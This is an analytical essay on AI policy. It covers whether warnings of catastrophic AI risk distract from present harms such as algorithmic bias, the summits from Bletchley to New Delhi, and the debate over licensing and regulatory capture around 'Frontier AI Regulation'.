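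This is a strong reply to the advice to stop talking about catastrophe. Price also reasonably objected that the editors had questioned scientists' motives and likened their warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, without comparable expertise on the other side. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), an earlier version of the reply, appeared within a month of the editorial.

But the rule only tells a government when to take a risk seriously, and it gives much less guidance on how to divide a budget. The two estimates for the shuttle differed by a factor of 1,000, even though the system existed and engineers had designed the part that failed. Estimates for AI are likely to be less reliable. Certainty also helps in practice, because officials who know how a harm came about have a better idea of how to prevent it. Price argued for a community that works on both kinds of risk rather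 than choosing between them.

### Who bears the harm

Many of the best-documented harms have fallen on people who could do little about them. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan describe a health-care algorithm that used past spending as a measure of medical need. Less money had gone to Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Amnesty International argued in *Sunak's AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact* that governments often present AI as a technical fix when they are really cutting costs, and that this worsens punitive policies towards marginalised people.

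The letter in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, whose signatories included Gebru, objected that technology executives had shaped media coverage of AI while its harms fell disproportionately on the signatories' own communities.

The pattern has exceptions. Fraudsters can use a cloned voice against a wealthy victim, and artists who lose commissions to image generators are not always poor. A catastrophe also might not affect everyone equally. An engineered pandemic would probably kill a larger share of people in places with few hospitals, so concern for those with less power is a reason to care about catastrophic risk too.

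The unequal distribution of harm supports the letter's demand for representation better than its complaint about the agenda. Unlike company executives, people on benefits usually can't get a meeting with a minister. Unless a government deliberately includes them, it could easily underestimate the harm they suffer, whatever it thinks about the risk of extinction.

### Present harms as preparation for future ones

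The letter's signatories wrote that tackling present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". The CDT communique's signatories also argued that a society without the institutions and laws to handle current problems would be unprepared for future ones. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, signed the communique, so this view was not confined to people who doubted those risks.

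Brauner and Chan, two AI researchers who had helped to organise the extinction statement, argued that preparation might carry over because both kinds of harm share root causes. Developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and competition pushes companies to release systems before checking them properly. The health-care algorithm is a small example of the first problem, since its designers wanted to measure need but used spending instead. A much more capable system with the wrong objective could do far more damage. Brauner and Chan recommended outside audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public control over computing power and data, and more money for safety and research on social effects. But they acknowledged that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

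Present harms might also make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the idea of a risk factor, which would not destroy humanity's future by itself but makes such a disaster more likely or harder to handle. The standard example is war between great powers, because it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

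Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen looked for similar effects from AI systems that already existed or were clearly on the way. Fear of losing a technological race could lead countries to neglect safety and cooperate less. Large companies could become too powerful for governments to regulate in the public interest. Surveillance could increase a state's control over its citizens, which matters because the paper's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. None of these routes requires human-level AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offered them as plausible hypotheses and did not estimate how much any of them adds to the risk.

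The argument that present harms and catastrophic risks share causes makes it reasonable to call work on present harms good preparation, though it is harder to defend calling it the best. A regulator that can inspect a hiring system has legal powers and experience that would help it inspect a frontier model. But removing stereotypes from training data won't stop someone from stealing the model's weights, and a right to appeal a benefits decision won't show whether a model can help make a virus, so these problems need their own specialists.

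In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered the related argument that guarding against human recklessness, malice and poor judgement would also take care of existential risk, making separate work on an AI takeover unnecessary. They accepted that it would reduce many serious risks, but pointed out that someone has to study how a takeover might happen to know which human failings matter most in one. And if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the advice to reduce human failings is true but useless.

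Treating both problems as one could also weaken the response to present harms. At the time of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London that defined AI safety broadly enough to include both threats to humanity and harms to individuals. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Brian Chen (2023), the policy director of Data & Society, worried that this would narrow the remedies on offer. He compared it with the Truman administration's promise of a right to safety for Black Americans. On the account Chen cites, that promise led to better-run police bureaucracies but left the wider system of punishment in place. Similarly, a safety programme might audit software that monitors warehouse staff without asking whether employers should have so much power to monitor them. This worry differs from the one about distraction because present harms would get attention but the wrong kind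 of remedy.

### The distraction argument

The distraction hypothesis was the most contentious of the four claims. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter argued in May 2023 that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people and the planet that AI is affecting now. Some critics of the industry disagreed. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes Alondra Nelson's working group, which held that both present harms and uncertain future hazards needed urgent attention.

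Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects, which in turn draw attention away from present harms. They asked whether each effect had occurred, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Supposed effect | What Swoboda and colleagues found |
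|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates | They are prominent, but probably because they already had money and power; other industries have usually played risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Little evidence; Google's chief executive, for example, called biased and inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline |
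| Politicians legislate for future AI and neglect the present | California passed laws on deepfakes, and Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and jobs |

They concluded that the argument was largely unsupported, though they accepted that some trade-offs were possible. They also said that searches for AI ethics topics had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on present harms were still receiving funding. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to DAIR, both more than its previous grants to them.

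This kind of evidence rules out a collapse in attention to present harms but not a smaller loss, because nobody knows how many laws, searches or grants there would have been without the warnings about extinction. ChatGPT increased every kind of interest in AI, so work on present harms could have grown while its share of the total shrank. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check the examples carefully, but they are public and easy to check.

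### The headline experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of this claim so far. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable question after seeing the answers.

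| | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US |
| Study 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| Study 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US |

Participants in three of the four groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate dangers, and the third only about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant wouldn't affect the results.

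Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The studies used three main measures:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 measured capability, Study 2 measured likelihood and impact, and Study 3 measured all three. Hoes and Gilardi split the measure after Study 1 because they realised the capability question might mix up probability and severity.

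The next table shows how reading the existential headlines affected ratings. A positive number means ratings went up. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
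| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If reading about catastrophe distracted people from immediate risks, their ratings of those risks should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, although only one increase was statistically significant. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in Study 2, less than 5% of the scale's range, and narrowly missed significance after adjustment. This fall may have been chance, since Study 3 had more participants and showed a small increase. It is still the only result that a defender of the distraction hypothesis could reasonably want retested.

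In every group in Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally. Some may have given high scores to anything that sounded bad.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, because by 2024 most participants, including those in the control group, would already have come across stories about AI and extinction. Separate ratings are also a weak test of competition for attention, because a participant can rate every risk highly. The team collected rankings and measured support for petitions and AI policies in some of the studies, but the article's main results are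 the ratings.

### Why readers are not governments

The *Nature* editors and the letter's signatories were mostly concerned about people who decide what to regulate, fund and discuss. The experiments did not reproduce the limits these people work within. A summit has limited time, for example, so it is harder for it to cover two topics than for a reader to worry about both.

Attention to catastrophic risk can displace work on present harms in ways that a survey of public opinion would not show. Suppose a minister has time for one AI bill in a parliamentary session. If she chooses one on frontier models, a bill on automated dismissal has to wait, even if she and every voter remain just as worried about dismissal. Similarly, a new institute that fills its posts with machine-learning engineers will have fewer posts for people who study welfare offices. Its staff will then tend to propose projects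 they know how to do, so early hiring can influence its work for years.

Warnings about extinction might also help address present harms, for example by persuading a government to set up a regulator that later takes on discrimination. To find out which happens, researchers would need records of budgets, staff, meetings and laws, preferably compared with those of a similar country where catastrophe received less attention. Hoes and Gilardi tested only the part of the distraction hypothesis that concerns the public.

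### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At least on its agenda, the Bletchley summit shows some crowding out of present harms. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' summaries of the first day's eight roundtables. Four were about risks, but only one of these covered the effects of frontier AI on society, such as election disruption, crime and inequality. The other three covered misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control. The remaining four roundtables were about what developers, governments, the international community and scientists should do.

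Participants brought present harms into the discussion anyway. Marietje Schaake, who signed the civil society communique, chaired the roundtable on society, which described known risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The scientists' roundtable called AI safety a sociotechnical challenge and warned about concentrated power. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) notes that the Bletchley Declaration recognised many existing uses and harms of AI before it discussed frontier AI.

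A focus on catastrophic risk may suit an international summit. Swoboda and colleagues compared it with climate conferences, which concentrate on global warming even though air pollution and habitat loss also matter. An engineered virus would cross borders, while each country can write its own rules on firing workers. The British government reasoned the same way, but the argument depends on someone addressing the domestic issues.

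That work was slow in Britain. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, came within a week of the summit and contained no general AI bill. A parliamentary committee and others criticised the omission. The speech carried over a data protection bill that the government described in its notes as "co-designed with industry, for industry". That bill lapsed before the 2024 election, but the next government's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept one of its main ideas, relaxing the limits on important decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement. People can still contest those decisions. Being "fired from your job by algorithm" was the first harm in the 2023 letter. Ministers loosened the rules most relevant to that harm citing growth, and fear of extinction had little to do with it.

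Later summits moved away from Bletchley's agenda. The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to safety, although 16 companies made new commitments there on frontier risks. France dropped the word "safety" from the title of its AI Action Summit in February 2025. The summit's five themes included public-interest AI and the future of work, and about 60 countries signed a final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. This stated agenda was much closer to what the letter's signatories had wanted.

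Investment got more of the publicity. President Macron announced €109 billion of private and foreign money for AI in France, and US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Britain said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity because it had paid too little attention to the risks of advanced AI. The unions had called Bletchley a missed opportunity for nearly the opposite reason.

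India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 continued in this direction. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, alongside skills, social inclusion, science, efficient and resilient systems, wider access to computing power and data, and economic development. The communique's signatories had asked for more voices from outside the Global North, and holding the summit in New Delhi partly met that request. However, inclusion mostly meant giving more people the benefits of AI, and protecting workers or welfare claimants from it was a smaller part of the agenda.

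### From safety to security

The clearest case of an institution dropping present harms is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In October 2023, the government had listed bias and disinformation among the risks the institute would explore, as part of its case that it was listening to critics of the Bletchley summit.

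This fits the distraction hypothesis better than anything in the experiments. One public body was responsible for both kinds of risk, and the government removed bias from its remit so that the body could concentrate on what it considered the most serious dangers. Research on loss of control continued, and in July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

But the new remit still covered some present harms, including fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Present harms stayed in the remit if ministers could describe them as crime or national security, and discrimination by an employer or a government department did not qualify. The announcement also presented the change as part of the government's plan for economic growth, and it came soon after the Trump administration had made clear that it disliked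 both AI regulation and work on bias. Economic growth and the Trump administration's views are at least as plausible as motives for the change as a fear of extinction.

Developments in the United States were similar. When President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025, he ended its provisions on discrimination and workers' rights as well as those on dangerous capabilities. In its July 2025 AI plan, his administration told the national standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The plan also called for testing frontier models for threats to national security, and the order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for examining models with strong cyber capabilities.

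Both causes therefore lost ground to economic growth as a government priority after 2023, but not equally. Work on catastrophic risks that overlapped with defence and policing kept its staff and some of its political support. Proposals for binding rules on companies did much worse. Britain's Labour government had promised to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Work on discrimination and automated decisions had no comparable support in government. The letter's signatories were right that these harms were vulnerable to neglect, though by 2025 their strongest competitors for ministers' attention were investment and national security.

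## "Frontier AI Regulation" and the charge of regulatory capture

The letter to Sunak accused a few large companies of trying to shape the rules on AI. That suspicion was strongest over licensing, which the chief executive of OpenAI and the president of Microsoft had publicly supported in May 2023. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* set out how licences might work. Critics argued that licences would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

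### What the paper proposed

Anderljung and colleagues argued that frontier models need regulation because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse once many people use a model, and others can steal, leak or copy it. They doubted that companies would deal with these problems on their own, and suggested that governments should:

- bring together AI ethics and safety experts, researchers, academics and consumer representatives to write safety standards, which could later become law
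- require developers to report on their models, audit them where necessary, and protect whistleblowers
- enforce the standards, perhaps starting with voluntary certification and moving on to a regulator that could investigate companies, fine them or bar them from the market.

The standards would link each model's release to its assessed risk. One of the paper's examples is an assistant that can help design vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape them. Its developer could release it with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on retraining and close monitoring. If a model could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it. Developers would repeat a lighter assessment after release, perhaps every three months.

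Licensing was the most demanding form of enforcement. A deployment licence would work much like drug approval, since the developer would have to show that it had met the standards before wide release. A development licence would apply before training and might require protection against theft and an advance risk assessment. Anderljung and colleagues thought development licences might be necessary because someone could steal a model before its release, or a company could use it internally without releasing it. They compared these licences with American rules on testing experimental aircraft and handling dangerous pathogens.

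"Frontier AI Regulation" described licensing as justified only for the riskiest activities, and only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It said that licensing could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023.

### The authors and the risks they admitted

Three of the paper's six lead authors worked for AI companies: Joslyn Barnhart at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe at OpenAI. The other 18 authors included Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, also listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and Yonadav Shavit of Harvard did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. In total, nine of the 24 authors had ties to AI companies. None of the 24 listed an affiliation with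 Meta, Hugging Face or Mozilla.

In "Frontier AI Regulation", Anderljung and colleagues discussed regulatory capture, warning that a regulator without enough expertise could come to depend on the companies it oversees and that licensing could concentrate power among licence holders. Their remedies included independent experts, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, waiting periods before regulators take industry jobs, and action against abuses of market dominance. They also wanted detailed input from academics and civil society before governments implemented any of the proposals.

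To protect small developers, "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested subsidies and a clear exemption for models trained with fewer than, say, 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 2023 prices, that much computing would cost around $100 million, more than most start-ups or universities could spend. Biden's executive order used the same threshold for its reporting rules three months later, though this doesn't prove that officials took it from the paper.

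"Frontier AI Regulation" named the danger of regulatory capture but didn't remove it, and most of the remedies it discussed would have needed money or legislation that its authors couldn't provide. But the paper is poor evidence of a hidden plan to exclude competitors, since it proposed exempting most of them.

### What economists mean by capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operated mainly for its benefit. An industry with political influence could ask for a cash subsidy, but that would attract new firms that take a share of it. Rules that keep new firms out let the existing ones keep the benefit. Stigler's main example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost buyers of petroleum products at least $5 billion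 a year. He reckoned that refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to share it with every new refinery.

Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. An essay in ProMarket objects that Stigler's phrase "as a rule" claims too much. Stigler's own figures show that politics can help small firms. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had more political influence than their market share suggested. Exempting small AI developers fits the same pattern.

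Later definitions vary widely. Dal Bó's 2006 review, *Regulatory Capture*, distinguishes a narrow sense, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that oversee them, from a broad sense, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the broad sense, under which a charity's successful campaign would also count as capture.

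The definition in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) is more useful for judging the AI disputes. Under it, capture occurs when industry influence brings about a policy that goes against the public interest. Lobbying for a good rule is therefore not capture, nor is lobbying unsuccessfully for a bad one, but persuading a government to adopt a weak rule may be. Moss and Carpenter, who edited the 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that capture comes in degrees and that researchers have to demonstrate it with evidence.

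### Three ways it could happen in AI

Critics of the 2023 proposals had at least three mechanisms of regulatory capture in mind: fixed costs that keep rivals out, regulators' dependence on industry expertise, and industry control over what counts as a risk.

Fixed costs are the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose that a rule requires every developer to pay for a testing team, an outside audit and better security, at a total cost of $10 million a year. The invented companies in this table differ in revenue and in how much they spend on their largest training run:

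| Developer | Annual revenue | Largest training run | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with runs below $100 million exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $10 billion | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Well-funded challenger | $200 million | $150 million | 5% | 5% |
| Small company | $40 million | $5 million | 25% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the rule could ruin the small company but would barely affect the large one. An exemption like the one Anderljung and colleagues suggested would mean the small company pays nothing. The challenger would still pay a share of its revenue 50 times as large as the market leader's, though $10 million adds only modestly to the cost of a $150 million training run.

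The exemption had a possible gap, since someone could download a model just below the threshold and train it past that point. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested minimal requirements for publishing the weights of models that used ten or a hundred times less computing than the threshold. At their prices, the lower cutoff would be about $1 million of computing, so the small company in the table could face those requirements if it released its $5 million model openly.

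Delay can matter as much as cost. American regulators took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application in 2018. A large company can sell its existing products while it waits, but a start-up with enough money for a year might not survive.

None of this shows that a rule is bad. The economist Sam Peltzman made this point about Stigler's theory, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Drug trials and the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis may do good on balance even though large firms can bear their costs much more easily than small ones.

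A regulator's dependence on industry expertise can distort a rule even if small companies pay nothing. A regulator that wants to know whether a model can attack computer networks may have to ask the engineers who built it, and they could be honest and still prefer tests that suit their product. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that fast innovation, a large gap in knowledge between companies and officials, and concentrated resources make AI especially prone to capture. The movement of staff between government and industry adds to the problem. One person Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

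Industry control over what counts as a risk is the form of capture closest to AI ethics researchers' complaint. A company benefits if legislators concentrate on what future models might do and leave its current products alone. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the attention to text and image generation had let policing, military and surveillance uses go ignored. The definition in *Frontier AI Regulation* could have had a similar effect, since by the paper's account no model then in use appeared to meet it. But Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and presented their proposal as one part of a wider policy.

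### Whether licensing would work

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would not achieve its own aims. They published the essay on 10 June, a month before *Frontier AI Regulation*, so they were responding to earlier calls for licensing, not to that paper. Their main point was that people who intend harm can train a model without a licence. To catch them, a government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs, and the number of data centres to monitor would grow as training became cheaper.

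Their example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models. Its developers trained it on 384 chips for 60 days:

384 × 60 × 24 = 552,960 chip-hours

At cloud prices of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that comes to between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. They also noted that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If the cost of training frontier models fell at the same rate, a $100 million model would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They concluded that licensing only the largest models would provide a delay of a few years at most.

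A few years could still be valuable, because software companies could use them to fix flaws that a dangerous model might exploit, and laboratories that make DNA to order could improve their screening of customers. The argument is much stronger against permanent licensing than against temporary licensing.

Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of products relied on one model, a security flaw could affect them all, and a job applicant whom the model wrongly rejected might be turned down by every employer that used it. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. Licensing could stifle competition even if governments couldn't fully enforce it, because a start-up with an office and investors would probably obey the law, while a criminal group or a foreign laboratory might not.

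*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examines whether an agency could run such a scheme. Its 11 authors included Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies bias and auditing, and Rishi Bommasani, whom Anderljung and colleagues had thanked for feedback. They found practical problems with testing, licensing and thresholds. A crash test imitates real car accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Developers also update their models often, so an agency would have to decide which changes require a new licence. As smaller models catch up with larger ones, a threshold based on computing power could miss the models that matter.

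The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows that licensing can work for narrower systems. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, and it was experimenting with approving some updates in advance. But *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists reasons why drug-style approval would suit frontier models badly, including the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about the risks. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), American free-speech protections would not rule out licensing, but the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model.

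Guha and colleagues considered licensing particularly prone to capture. They cited research that linked lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher probability that a state would license health-care occupations. But they also cited studies in which licensing improved the quality of previously unregulated health services.

Most of these problems are reasons not to introduce licensing before reliable tests exist. Anderljung and colleagues largely agreed, writing that suitable standards and evaluation methods were still at an early stage. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommended that harmful incidents be reported and that outside audits have government oversight. These measures would let officials learn about the risks without a large new agency.

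The effect on competition also depends on who needs a licence. A bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham in July 2023 would have required one only from dominant platforms, including those that offer generative AI, so the burden would have fallen on the leading companies rather than their challengers. Guha and colleagues objected that the bill could miss dangerous models from small companies, since OpenAI had been fairly obscure before ChatGPT.

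### Altman's request and the accusations that followed

Sam Altman told a US Senate committee on 16 May 2023 that Congress should create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could also withdraw licences, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Altman added that new laws should not stop smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers from innovating. Many people were still suspicious because the head of the best-known AI company was asking for a requirement his own company could probably meet.

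The best-known accusations came in late October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture through massive corporate lobbying. Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Ng and LeCun were attacking the extinction warnings and the lobbying around them, not the text of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

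Both had interests of their own. Ng ran a fund that builds and invests in AI start-ups, and Meta was giving away models that licensing might have restricted. Wei and colleagues questioned whether some accusations of regulatory capture were sincere, citing those made by LeCun and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as examples. They also pointed to Boston, where complaints that taxi regulation was captured helped justify deregulating taxis when ride-hailing companies arrived. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, uses its title as a name for this tactic, in which an industry complains of capture to avoid regulation.

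AI ethics researchers use "regulatory capture" for almost the opposite problem. Many feared that large AI companies would escape effective rules altogether, whereas Ng and LeCun feared that the companies would get rules strict enough to exclude competitors. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) warns that these companies' control over regulation and public debate threatens the rule of law.

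### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI's record in Europe supports the ethics researchers' version. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. The company had argued in a paper sent to European officials in September 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk, a label that would have brought strict obligations. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites OpenAI's paper as an example of regulatory capture. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 did not automatically treat such models as high-risk, and gave their developers separate duties instead. OpenAI said it had written the paper at policymakers' request.

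Altman also said in London, eight days after his Senate testimony, that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the remark within days. OpenAI's two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can want licences for much more powerful future models and light rules for present ones. But that combination would also suit a company with products already on sale.

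In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using regulation to limit competition, and two of them were doubtful. One of the two said that raising barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

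The interviewees also described how companies exert influence. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. Some saw voluntary measures, including Anthropic's safety policy and the 2023 White House commitments, as another form of influence because they could become the starting point for law. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want their existing practices written into law, so that they would have little to change while competitors had to catch up.

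The study's sample was small and not random, and the interviewer showed people a list of possible forms of influence, which may have prompted some answers. The lead author was a fellow at RAND, a research institute whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, had publicly called for licensing. Still, most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

Lobbying records show that companies had extensive access to policymakers in 2023. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% that year, and industry hired 85% of them. Industry also accounted for 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission officials registered that year. These figures don't show what the companies wanted, but one congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

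The history of the wider technology industry also makes the barrier theory less likely. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It adds that other groups, such as lawyers, media companies and the health-care industry, could try to influence an AI regulator because AI threatens their incomes.

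### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

To show regulatory capture in Wei and colleagues' sense, a critic would need to establish what a company asked for, that its influence changed the rule, and that the public was worse off as a result. Drafts of the rule from before and after the lobbying would help, as would a comparison of the company's private requests with its public statements. Three recent disputes provide only some of this evidence.

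In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and a venture investor, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law on frontier models. Amodei replied that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

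The fixed-cost argument is weak here because the law's heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. The two smaller companies in the table are below the revenue threshold and would not have to meet them. Sacks could argue more convincingly that the law favors Anthropic because it requires large developers to publish safety policies, which Anthropic was already doing. But even then, the cost of catching up would fall on other very large companies.

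A year later, Anthropic faced the opposite complaint. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

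The leaked bill is rare direct evidence of what a company privately asked for. It fits the fear of weak rules much better than the fear of high barriers to entry. But the bill had not become law, so it shows an attempt to influence regulation rather than successful capture. The company may also have offered a weaker bill because it thought a stronger one would fail.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait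 for one.

An official exemption that let the leading companies slow down together would resemble the benefits Stigler described, because an industry can raise its profits by limiting what it produces. But similar public statements don't prove an agreement, and Amodei and Altman didn't agree about the exemption. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could let companies warn each other about a dangerous test result without letting them coordinate releases or prices.

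### Interested parties and good rules

A rule isn't wrong just because a company benefits from it. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Judging the ban would require finding out how it affected drinking and crime. Similarly, the fact that OpenAI might gain from licensing doesn't show whether a licence would stop a dangerous release.

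Interests matter more when nobody outside a company can check its claims. If a developer says its model is too dangerous to publish, and only its own staff have tested it, officials have good reason to ask who benefits. They should ask the same when an investor in open models says the danger is imaginary. Independent tests would help in both cases.

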